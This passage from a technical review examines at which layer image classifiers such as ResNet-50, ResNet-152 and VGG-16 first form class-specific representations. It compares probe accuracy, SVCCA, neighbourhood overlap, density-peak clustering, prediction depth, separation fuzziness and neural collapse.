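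Their probes reached 33% after stage 1, 49% after stage 2, 68% after stage 3 and 76% after stage 4, compared with 12%, 24%, 49% and 69% for Alain and Bengio's probes. The difference is largest in the early stages, where the maps are large and averaging discards the most information.

With the larger probes, half of the final accuracy is about 38%, and the network reaches it between blocks 4 and 7 instead of at block 11. By block 13 it is within 0.1 percentage points of 90% of the final accuracy, a level Alain and Bengio's curve reaches only at block 16. The two studies used separately trained copies of ResNet-50 and fitted their probes differently, so pooling may not explain the whole shift. Still, a "first layer" from a probe means little unless the study reports how it pooled the activations.

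The probe can also learn its own pooling. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares methods that learn how much weight to give each position in an image. Plain averaging is the special case in which all positions get equal weight. A probe with learned weights can pick out a small object that averaging would dilute, but it is no longer a purely linear classifier.

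### Most early class information does not depend on the class labels

Goyal and colleagues also fitted probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes to copies of ResNet-50 that had never been trained on those classes. One had learned to recognise the 205 kinds of scene in the Places205 dataset. Another had learned, without human labels, to work out how nine tiles of a photograph had been shuffled. A third had random weights.

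| What the ResNet-50 was trained on | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 11.6% | 33.3% | 48.7% | 67.9% | 75.5% |
| Scene labels | 13.2% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 58.2% | 51.7% |
| Shuffled tiles of ImageNet photographs | 12.4% | 28.0% | 39.9% | 45.7% | 34.2% |
| Nothing (random weights) | 9.6% | 13.7% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 5.6% |

After the first convolution, a linear probe reaches 9.6% accuracy on the random network, only two points below the network trained on ImageNet classes. That is nearly a hundred times better than chance, so above-chance accuracy at this layer is almost no evidence of what the network has learned. By the end of stage 1, the trained network is about 20 points ahead. If a class first appears where training makes it easier to identify, then classes first appear in stage 1.

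But the scene network, which was trained without ImageNet's class labels, is less than two points behind at the end of stage 1 and less than three behind at the end of stage 2. Even the network trained on shuffled tiles reaches 40% by then. Most of what a probe can use in the first half of ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from features useful for many visual tasks. Training on the ImageNet classes makes a large difference only in the last two stages, where the other networks fall behind and then get worse.

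This is some of the best probe evidence on where class-specific representations first appear, because it separates the effect of the class labels from the effect of training in general. However, scenes contain objects, so training on scene labels may indirectly teach a network something about ImageNet's classes. Goyal and colleagues also caution that testing on ImageNet favours the network trained on ImageNet, partly because that network and its probes are trained on the same photographs.

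AlexNet shows a similar pattern, although the effect of training appears sooner. *Split-Brain Autoencoders* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) reports that probe accuracy rises from 19% to 50% across the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, but stays between 12% and 17% in one with random weights. The trained network is eight points ahead at the first layer, but this lead again doesn't require class labels. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, an AlexNet trained on shuffled tiles reached 20% at its first layer, against 19% for one trained on the classes.

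### Correlating a layer with one class's logit

These accuracies are averages over all classes, but in the previous section's plots some classes seemed to separate much earlier than others. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) measured how closely each layer correlates with the logit of a single class.

SVCCA stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It describes a unit by its outputs for every image in a dataset, so each unit becomes a vector with one entry per image. A layer is then the space of all weighted sums of its units' vectors. To compare two layers $X$ and $Y$, the method first applies a singular value decomposition to each and keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation, since the remaining ones are mostly noise. It then looks for the weighted sum in each layer that correlates best with a weighted sum in the other:

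$$\rho = \max_{a,\,b} \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma_{XY}\,b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}\,a}\;\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma_{YY}\,b}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the weights, $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariances within each layer, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance between them. The method then finds further pairs of directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages all the correlations to measure the similarity of the two layers. Convolutional layers have so many values that Raghu and colleagues first apply a Fourier transform to each channel, which splits the calculation into small blocks.

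If $Y$ is a single logit, there is only one correlation to find, and the calculation amounts to a linear regression that predicts the logit from the layer's activations. This closely resembles a linear probe, except that the target is the network's own score for the class instead of the true label.

Raghu and colleagues applied the Fourier version to five classes in a ResNet trained on ImageNet: fire truck, two kinds of terrier, husky and Eskimo dog. The correlation with the fire truck logit grew much earlier in the network than the correlations with the four dog logits. The curves for the two terriers were very close, as were those for the husky and the Eskimo dog.

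It makes sense that fire trucks come first, because they are large, often red and unlike most other things in ImageNet, while a husky has to be told apart from more than a hundred other breeds of dog. The result also agrees with Hoyt and Owen's plots, in which trousers separated from other clothes in the first block and shirts separated from coats only in the last.

However, a high correlation with the fire truck logit doesn't mean that a layer can identify fire trucks. Very few ImageNet photographs show one, so the correlation depends mostly on how the logit varies among pictures of other things. A layer that responds to red paint and large vehicles might predict much of that variation without being able to tell a fire truck from a red lorry. The matching curves for similar dogs are also less informative than they look. If the network gives huskies and Eskimo dogs nearly the same scores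 on most images, their logits will correlate about equally with every layer. Five hand-picked classes are too few to show how much the depth varies across the other 995.

### Images that the network gets wrong

A class can also be easier to identify in the middle of a network than at the end. Alsallakh and colleagues found this for a few simple classes, such as ping-pong balls. In *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information*, Dharmaretnam and Fyshe (2018) looked for the same effect in images that VGG-16 misclassifies and concluded that the correct class can be recovered from intermediate layers.

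They used word vectors instead of training a probe. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word appears, so words with related meanings get similar vectors. For each misclassified image, they measured how strongly its activations in a given layer correlated with those of correctly classified images of other things, which gave a profile of what the image resembled. They made matching profiles from the word vectors for the true class and for the class the network had wrongly chosen. An image passed if its profile was closer to the true class's profile, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

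Dharmaretnam and Fyshe took pairs of concepts and tested whether the image profiles matched the right words. At the final layer of VGG-16, the profiles matched correctly 94% of the time. For misclassified images, the profiles were significantly closer to the true class at the first convolutions of the fourth and fifth blocks, but this advantage had disappeared by the last fully connected layer.

This is weak evidence. There were only 36 misclassified images, and the reported p-value was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. They tested all 16 layers with weights, so about 0.8 of them would be expected to pass that cut-off by chance. They don't describe any correction for this, though they did correct for multiple comparisons in a larger follow-up, Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021), *Words as a window*. "Recovered" also overstates the result, because the test compares the true class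 with only one alternative, and someone who didn't already know the right answer couldn't use it to pick the class out of a thousand.

### Weak probes and strong probes

Alain and Bengio considered giving their probes extra layers but decided it was too early, partly because the fitting would no longer be convex. Others worry that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, and that its accuracy would then be wrongly attributed to structure in the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using the language model ELMo.

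Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
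|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe's hidden layer adds only a tenth of a point on the real task but makes the probe far better at memorising. The choice of score also changes which of the network's layers ranks higher, since the first has better accuracy but the second has better selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may exist only because word identity is easier to access there.

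Control tasks do not transfer directly to image classes, although they are still a standard recommendation and Barez and colleagues describe them in their 2026 survey. The control works for text because the same words occur in both the training and the test sentences, so memorising the words' random labels helps a probe on the test. Photographs don't recur in this way, so if each one had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on held-out photographs, however powerful it was. Testing on held-out photographs therefore already prevents this kind of memorisation from inflating a probe's score. However, a powerful probe could still learn to recognise the classes from scratch.

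Other researchers prefer the strongest probe available, arguing that a weak one underestimates the information in a layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) takes this view and also criticises control tasks, arguing that they can be trivial and look nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where the control was misleading. Its probe did well on random labels, which should have meant that the probe was learning the task itself rather than reading information from the layer, but other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a layer cannot itself encode what the control task requires.

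Strong probes can't determine where a class first appears in a network. The strongest probe for an image is a whole trained classifier. Applied to raw pixels, it would identify the class about as well as anything could, and by the data processing inequality, no later layer could contain more information about the class than the pixels do. The input would therefore count as the first layer for every class and every network. This is correct as a claim about information, but it doesn't show what the network's layers do.

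In terms of Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information, the dispute is over which family of predictors to allow. Linear classifiers suit the end of the network, where the network itself uses one. Activations from earlier layers still have to pass through many non-linear layers, so a linear probe can miss structure that the network will be able to use. Suppose again that cats form clumps at −1 and +1 on a line, with cars at 0. No linear probe can separate them, but a layer with two ReLU units can, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$, which is 1 for cats and 0 for cars. A linear probe can therefore have poor accuracy at an early layer even when the network has nearly finished separating the classes.

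*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn or describe the probe. A complicated probe then scores well only if its extra accuracy saves more bits than its complexity adds.

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be, and so gives results for both linear and non-linear probes. Some recent work suggests that the choice matters less for comparing layers than for measuring any one of them. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of language and vision-language models, non-linear probes were more accurate overall, but in one model accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then fell with both kinds of probe. Spiridonov and colleagues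 found a similar pattern in convolutional networks when they reconstructed each layer's input. Larger decoders recovered more, but in 18 of 20 cases they gave the same result as the linear decoder on whether the trained layer or a random one preserved more of its input.

Some results show the limits of linear probes. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) fitted them to an early, a middle and a deep layer of several convolutional networks and transformers. For most models the deep layer was best at identifying textures, but the linear probes could not capture how different sets of texture images were related, while a non-linear measure could. It is also not always obvious whether a study's probe is linear. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) proves that a geometric probe from earlier work on networks trained with wrong labels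 is quadratic.

In image classifiers, a linear probe's accuracy is most safely read as a lower bound on how much class information later layers could use. Accuracy would probably still rise with depth under a different probe, but it might cross a given threshold at a different block. A stronger probe is likely to help most in the early layers, where a linear probe leaves the most class information unextracted.

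### What a probe can find and what the network uses

Probes are good at finding layers that contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately awkward MNIST classifier with 128 fully connected layers and a skip connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, so the training loss alone would not have revealed a problem, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

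Even when a probe succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the network uses the information the probe found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probes with interventions that swap activations between images, using vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that contained objects, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet swapping the activations changed the prediction. A probe can therefore point to a layer that is too early or too late.

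Two studies found similar gaps between what a probe can decode and what affects the output in models that process language. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although the causal effect was concentrated around one early layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the activations into separate features and found an overlap of only about 12% between those the probe relied on and those that affected the model's output. Removing the shared features changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

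None of these models is a convolutional classifier, so the size of the gap could be different in those networks. The sign-swapping experiment in the first section suggests that they do have a gap. In that ResNet, the prediction hardly followed the signs of the swapped activations until the last few blocks, while Alain and Bengio's probes could already identify the class of a fifth of ImageNet photographs by block 6 of ResNet-50.

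## Measuring whether images of a class lie together

Distance-based measures test whether images of a class lie close to one another, which a linear probe does not require. In large networks trained on ImageNet, these measures usually place the first class-specific representations in a much later layer than probes do, often within a few steps of the output. In smaller networks, and with other ways of summarising distances, every layer can contribute about equally.

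### Counting neighbours of the same class

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, measured how often an image's nearest neighbours in a layer belong to its own class. For each of $N$ images, they found the $k$ other images with the closest activation vectors, using ordinary straight-line distance. Let $A^{l}_{ij}$ be 1 if image $j$ is one of the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ in layer $l$, and 0 otherwise. Let $A^{\text{class}}_{ij}$ be 1 if the two images have the same class, and 0 otherwise. The layer's neighbourhood overlap is

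$$\chi^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} A^{l}_{ij}\,A^{\text{class}}_{ij}$$

Neighbourhood overlap is 1 if every image has only neighbours from its own class and 0 if no image has a neighbour from its own class. Rauber and colleagues' neighbourhood hit is the same quantity computed on a two-dimensional plot. Neighbourhood overlap is computed in the layer's full space, so it avoids the distortions of t-SNE.

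Doimo and colleagues used 300 images from each of 300 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, 90,000 in all, and set $k$ to 30. Their results changed little over a wide range of $k$. If neighbours were random, the overlap would be about 0.003. They tested published ResNets, VGGs, GoogLeNet and DenseNets (in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block).

They studied ResNet-152 in the most detail. It resembles ResNet-50 but has 50 residual blocks instead of 16. They count three layers per block, and the last stage begins after layer 142. They report that the overlap rose from 0.10 at layer 142 to 0.72 over the next few layers. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis written in 2022 and posted in October 2025, gives the intermediate values.

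| Layer of ResNet-152 | Position | Neighbourhood overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | Block 47, the end of the third stage | 0.10 |
| 145 | Block 48 | 0.2 |
| 148 | Block 49 | 0.5 |
| 151 | Block 50, the last | 0.7 |
| 153 | Output | 0.83 |

Nearly all of the rise happens in the last three blocks. But an overlap of 0.10 is already about thirty times chance level, so the choice of threshold matters for this measure too.

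The images also split into groups that the averages don't show. At layer 142, most images had almost no neighbours from their own class, but a small group had many. At layer 151, one group still had mixed neighbourhoods, while in another, almost all of each image's neighbours were from its own class. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which crystals form at a few points in a liquid before the rest solidifies.

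They also compared each layer's neighbourhoods with those of the next layer. From shortly after the input up to layer 142, consecutive layers shared about 95% of their neighbours, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. The step after layer 142 alone replaced 45%. The network also enters its last stage at that step, and ResNet-50's probe accuracy jumped most at the same boundary, so the change in map size may explain some of the abruptness. It can't explain all of it, because earlier stage boundaries also reshuffled the neighbours without bringing many images of the same class together.

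Ten other networks showed the same pattern, with an overlap near zero for most of the depth and a steep rise close to the end. Doimo and colleagues report that the rise tends to be steeper and closer to the output in deeper networks. AlexNet reached an overlap of only 0.37 at its output, against 0.80 for VGG-19. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the overlap rose much more smoothly. Doimo and colleagues suggest this is because those datasets lack ImageNet's many levels of categories.

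All 90,000 images came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned their labels. Overlap in the last layers would probably be lower for new photographs.

### Finding clusters without the labels

Neighbourhood overlap requires someone to choose the classes in advance. Doimo and colleagues therefore also looked for density peaks, which are regions of activation space where images are packed more tightly than in the surroundings. The search has five steps:

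1. Estimate the density around each image from the distance $r_i$ to its 30th nearest neighbour:

$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\, r_i^{\,d}}$$

Here $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $d$ is the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the images vary locally. The intrinsic dimension is usually between 10 and 100, even in layers with around 100,000 activations.

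2. Mark an image as a peak if it has a higher density than all its $k$ neighbours and is not itself a neighbour of any denser image.
3. Give every other image the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density, so that each image "climbs" to a peak.
4. For each pair of touching peaks, find the densest point on the border between them, called the saddle.
5. Merge two peaks if the drop from the peak to the saddle could be a statistical accident. With the thesis's settings, a peak has to be at least three times as dense as the saddle to survive.

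The study uses the class labels only after clustering, to check what the clusters contain. It compares clusters with labels using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the two agree on whether a pair of images belongs together. The index corrects for chance, so random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

### Broad groups form before single classes

In raw pixels, most images fell into two large clusters, one light and one dark. By layer 34 of ResNet-152, the end of the second stage, only a single peak remained. A few very plain pictures, such as dots or blobs on a uniform background, dominated the neighbourhoods there. One of these pictures was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images.

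Such hubs are common in spaces with a high intrinsic dimension. If almost every image has the same few neighbours, the overlap must be close to zero even if the layer contains plenty of information about the class. A low overlap in the middle of the network is therefore weak evidence that class information is missing.

Two large peaks appeared at layer 97, about two thirds of the way through the network. One held mostly animals and the other mostly artefacts, the two categories that cover 95% of the images. The peaks matched these categories only loosely, with an adjusted Rand index of at most 0.22. At layer 142, the two peaks still held 97% of the images and did not correspond to the 300 individual classes.

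After that the clusters broke up quickly. At layer 145 they included groups of related classes, such as insects, four-wheeled vehicles, and a few fluffy breeds of dog (Samoyed, keeshond and chow). By layer 148 there were clusters for birds, ships and buildings, and a few single classes had their own clusters, including iPods, piggy banks and beer bottles. From layer 152 on, there was roughly one peak per class. The adjusted Rand index for the 300 classes rose from 0 to 0.55 over these last layers.

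This order agrees with what Alsallakh and colleagues saw in heatmaps and what Hoyt and Owen saw in t-SNE plots. The clustering is stronger evidence because it used neither labels nor a two-dimensional picture. The broad groups are still present at the output, where the saddles between peaks are denser for similar dog breeds than for unrelated animals.

Doimo also examined an untrained ResNet-152, in which more than 85% of the images stayed in clusters of over 1,000 at every analysed layer, so the small clusters for individual classes come from training. In VGG-19, too, classes separated mainly in the fully connected layers at the end. AlexNet never produced clean clusters. Its index for the 300 classes was only 0.05 at the output, although it classifies 56.5% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly.

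### Why overlap jumps while probe accuracy climbs

In ResNet-50, probe accuracy climbed through most of the network. A made-up example shows how an image's nearest neighbours can still be almost random with respect to class in a layer where a linear classifier works perfectly.

Suppose a layer has 1,001 activations. The first is very close to +1 for every cat image and very close to −1 for every car image. The other 1,000 reflect things unrelated to class, such as background and lighting, and vary independently with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both classes. A linear classifier can separate the two classes without error using only the sign of the first activation.

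Now take one cat, with values $x_j$ on the nuisance axes, and measure its squared distance to other images with values $Y_j$. The nuisance axes contribute

$$\sum_{j=1}^{1000}(x_j - Y_j)^2$$

If the values are normally distributed, each term has a variance of $2 + 4x_j^2$. The $x_j^2$ add up to about 1,000, so the sum has a variance of about $2{,}000 + 4{,}000 = 6{,}000$ and a standard deviation of about 77. Being a car instead of a cat adds only $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$. The nuisance axes therefore almost entirely determine which images are nearest.

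Suppose that later layers gradually shrink the nuisance axes and leave the first activation alone. With 300 images per class and 30 neighbours, the overlap would change roughly as follows:

| Standard deviation of each nuisance axis | Linear classifier | Neighbourhood overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 53% |
| 1/2 | 100% | 60% |
| 1/3 | 100% | 73% |
| 1/5 | 100% | 95% |

Chance is 50% here. The spread in squared distance falls with the square of the nuisance axes' size, so shrinking those axes steadily has little effect at first and a large effect later. A probe can ignore the nuisance axes by giving them zero weight, whereas distance counts every axis equally. In a real network, probe accuracy also rises because later layers make more classes linearly separable. Each layer can add a little to probe accuracy long before class accounts for enough of the total distance to determine which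 images are neighbours.

Doimo compared the two approaches in ResNet-152. He averaged each channel over its feature map and fitted linear probes to the same 90,000 images, using five sixths for training and one sixth for validation. Probe accuracy for the 300 classes rose almost linearly with depth and peaked only after layer 151, whereas the adjusted Rand index for those classes stayed at zero for most of the network and then rose sharply. For the split between animals and objects, probe accuracy levelled off at about layer 124.

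Doimo's explanation of the difference is similar to the made-up example. A probe can use the labels to draw a boundary through a cloud of uniform density, while the search for peaks finds two clusters only if there is a sparser region between them. The probes' validation images were held out from the probes' training but not from the network's, so the probes' accuracy in the late layers may be too high. This shouldn't affect the contrast in shape, since both methods used the same images.

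### Distance to the average of a class

One can also compare an image with the average of each class instead of with individual neighbours. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) average the activation vectors of each class's training images in a layer to get the class centre $\mu_c$. Their nearest-class-centre classifier assigns an image with activation vector $h$ to the class with the smallest $\lVert h - \mu_c\rVert$. They define a network's effective depth as the first layer where this classifier's error on the training images is no higher than a tolerance $\epsilon$. If no layer qualifies, the effective depth is the number of layers.

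Although the rule uses distances, it is a linear classifier. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\mu_c^{\top}h + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which distance is smallest. The rule therefore picks the class with the largest $2\mu_c^{\top}h - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, which is a linear score with weights $2\mu_c$ and constant $-\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. If this classifier makes no mistakes on the training images at some layer, the classes are perfectly linearly separable at that layer. With a tolerance of zero, effective depth can therefore never be earlier than the first layer where the same images are perfectly linearly separable. It can be later, because a probe's weights can take any values, while the nearest-class-centre classifier's weights are fixed by the class averages.

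Averaging cancels out much of the irrelevant variation. In the example with cats and cars, the two class centres would differ almost only on the first axis if each class had enough images. The nearest-class-centre classifier would then be perfect even though each image's neighbours were nearly random. Effective depth may therefore come well before neighbourhood overlap becomes high.

Galanti and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks without skip connections. After two small convolutions that shrink the image, these networks have $L$ identical layers, so differences in layer size can't distort the comparison. With 400 channels and at least eight of these layers, the eighth and all later layers reached about 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the nearest-class-centre rule. They call these networks "effectively of depth 7", so they seem to number layers from zero.

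On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks of different depths had nearly the same effective depth at any given tolerance, averaged over five sets of starting weights. In a narrower CIFAR-10 network, going from 16 to 20 layers only changed the test error from 26.6% to 26.5%. In these networks, the images of each class gather around their centre after a roughly fixed number of layers, and any extra layers come after that point. The next section discusses such late layers, called the "tunnel".

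This seems to conflict with the ImageNet results, where overlap rises near the output however deep the network is. The measures and datasets differ, and so does the position of the extra layers. ResNet-152 has 36 blocks in its third stage and ResNet-50 has six, but both have three in the last stage. Most of the added depth therefore comes before the final change in feature-map size. If that change helps bring images of the same class together, overlap will rise later in deeper ResNets. Galanti and colleagues' networks keep the same feature-map size after their first two convolutions.

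They then replaced some of the training labels with random ones and trained ten-layer networks:

| Dataset | Tolerance | Random labels | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | None | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 10% or 25% | 6 |
| MNIST | 1% | None | 5 |
| MNIST | 1% | 2% | 10 |

Galanti and colleagues conclude that harder labels need more layers. But the tolerance in each of these experiments is smaller than the share of wrong labels. A layer that grouped every MNIST image by its true digit would still disagree with nearly 2% of the assigned labels and so fail the 1% test. The rise from 5 to 10 may therefore show where the network finishes memorising the wrong labels, and the digits may still form groups as early as before. The paper also reports that, on test images, the random labels tended to harm the nearest-class-centre classifiers in intermediate layers less than they harmed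 the full network, which supports this interpretation.

### A separate layer for each image

Images of one class can reach their final group at different layers, as the split neighbourhoods in ResNet-152 suggest. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) therefore assigns each image a layer, called its prediction depth.

An image's prediction depth is measured by finding its 30 nearest neighbours among the training images at the input, at selected layers and at the softmax output, and taking the most common class at each point. The prediction depth is the earliest point from which this class always matches the network's final answer. An image has depth 0 if the two match from the raw pixels onward. Because the definition uses the network's answer and not the true label, it also works for images that the network gets wrong.

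A class can win the vote even when overlap is low. If 8 of a frog image's 30 neighbours are frogs and no other class has more than 4, the vote is "frog", but the overlap is only 0.27. Prediction depth can therefore be well before the layer where most neighbours share the image's class.

Baldock and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers. In ResNet-18, the average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Within each dataset, the prediction depths of individual images ranged over many layers. Clear examples of a class tended to have lower prediction depths than mislabelled or confusing ones. Image difficulty matched more closely between the two convolutional networks than between VGG-16 and the fully connected network.

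To see whether early answers were more reliable, they trained 250 copies of ResNet-18 on different random selections of the training images. Almost every copy usually gave the same answer for images with a low prediction depth, and that answer was more likely to be correct. For images that settled late, the answer often varied with the starting weights and the training images.

Looking at a single layer can be misleading, as training with wrong labels shows. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, the nearest-neighbour vote for a mislabelled image tended to favour its original class in VGG-16's earlier layers and changed to the assigned label only in later ones. This is consistent with the suspected explanation that random labels raise effective depth by adding exceptions for the late layers to memorise.

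The reverse can happen to correctly labelled photographs that the network has not seen in training. Some ostriches, for example, had neighbours from the right class in early layers and then drifted towards another class. Among the 100 CIFAR-10 images that showed this pattern most strongly, a vote at layer 4 of ResNet-18 was right 98% of the time, compared with 25% for the full network. This is a much larger effect than Dharmaretnam and Fyshe found in VGG-16. However, Baldock and colleagues chose the images partly because they settled early when the network was trained with their labels, which favours images whose early neighbours belong to the right class. This selection requires the labels, so the 98% does not mean that layer 4 is generally a better classifier.

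The training method can also shift the whole distribution. When Baldock and colleagues trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a loss that does not reward confident answers and a very small learning rate, the training images formed clusters only in the last layers. They changed the loss and the optimiser together, so it is unclear from this experiment which change was responsible.

### Equal progress at every layer

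He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a pattern in which no layer stands out as the first. They compare how much images vary within a class with how much the class averages differ. If $S_w$ is the covariance matrix of images around their class averages, and $S_b$ is the covariance matrix of the class averages around the overall average, their "separation fuzziness" is

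$$D = \operatorname{Tr}\left(S_w S_b^{+}\right)$$

Here $S_b^{+}$ is a form of inverse that works only in the directions where class averages differ. A lower $D$ means better separation. In well-trained networks, they found that

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0$$

where $D_0$ is the value for raw pixels and $\rho$ is a constant below 1. Each layer multiplies the fuzziness by about the same factor, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. In nine fully connected networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation between depth and the logarithm of $D$ was between −0.997 and −1.000.

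A 20-layer network had $\rho = 0.818$, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. It fell below half its original value by layer 4 and below a tenth by layer 12. Either threshold gives a definite "first layer", but nothing special happens at that layer.

The law describes the training images and holds only late in training, once the later layers, which improve more slowly at first, have caught up with the early ones. It also disappeared when He and Su left out batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. Most of their experiments used fully connected networks, but they also found the pattern in two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-13, on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In ResNets and DenseNet-161, it appeared when they measured whole blocks instead of single layers. They say the fit is looser in some convolutional networks and that they don't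 know why.

The difference in measures explains part of the contrast with ResNet-152's sudden jump. Linear transformations leave $D$ roughly unchanged, so shrinking irrelevant directions has little effect on it. With enough cats and cars in the made-up example, $D$ would be close to zero from the start, because the classes hardly vary along the one axis where their averages differ. Neighbourhood overlap would still rise from 53% to 95%. A network could therefore improve steadily by He and Su's measure and then rearrange its neighbourhoods suddenly near the end.

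Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) found in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* that many networks do not follow the law. They used the logarithm of a simpler ratio, $\operatorname{Tr}(S_w)/\operatorname{Tr}(S_b)$, which counts variation in every direction. For the cats and cars, this ratio would start at about 1,000. This difference in measures may explain some of the disagreement with He and Su, but Shi and colleagues also showed that training settings change the pattern even when the measure stays the same.

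Most of their experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST. They varied the non-linearity by changing how much of a negative value each unit lets through, from all of it (a linear network) to none of it (ReLU). They also varied the randomness of training through noisy data and labels, the learning rate, the batch size and dropout, which switches off random units during training. With strong non-linearity and little randomness, most of the separation happened in the later layers. More randomness spread the separation evenly across the layers, and a great deal of randomness moved most of it to the early layers.

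Their theory compares the network to a row of blocks joined by springs, with someone pulling on the last block. How far each spring stretches represents how much one layer separates the classes. Friction, which represents non-linearity, absorbs some of the pull, so the springs furthest from the last block stretch least. Shaking the blocks, which represents randomness in training, helps them slide and makes the springs stretch more evenly. The theory is an analogy rather than a derivation from the network's equations, but it reproduces the observed patterns well.

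The only convolutional network in the main experiments had seven layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. Before dropout was increased, most of the separation between classes happened in the later layers. More dropout spread the separation more evenly across layers and improved test accuracy, as the theory predicts. The layer at which a class becomes distinct therefore depends on how the network is trained, even when the architecture and images stay the same.

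### Neural collapse before the last layer

All of these measures detect some form of clustering, which can become extreme in the last hidden layer. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the variation within each class becomes negligible. Nearly all images in a class then have the same activation vector, a state called neural collapse. The class averages also spread out at equal angles, and the final classifier eventually gives the same results as the nearest-class-centre rule.

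Other researchers then looked for partial collapse in earlier layers. *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) found that variation within classes shrinks with depth relative to variation between them. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones. Both papers present their results as properties of deep classifiers in general, so they are less direct evidence about convolutional networks than the studies of ResNets and VGGs.

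Parker and colleagues found that different parts of collapse happen at different depths. Almost all of the reduction in variation within classes happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class averages grew throughout the network. A class can therefore become compact early, even though its average points in nearly the same direction as those of similar classes until much later. They also found that the shallower layers were enough for simple datasets, while harder ones needed the whole network. This fits Doimo and colleagues' explanation for the smoother change on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as well as Baldock and colleagues' ranking of datasets.

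Collapse is not guaranteed to spread through all the layers. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied a simplified model in which several linear layers follow features that training can set freely. Earlier work had shown that full collapse is the best solution with a single linear layer. They proved that it is only a local optimum with three or more linear layers and at least four classes, because arrangements that use fewer dimensions produce larger logits from weights of the same overall size. In the limit of very many layers, the best arrangement they found spaces the class averages evenly around a circle, which leaves neighbouring classes much closer in angle than collapse does. They also found that wide, randomly initialised networks tend towards collapse anyway, which may be why researchers observe it so often.

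## Training experiments that move the layer

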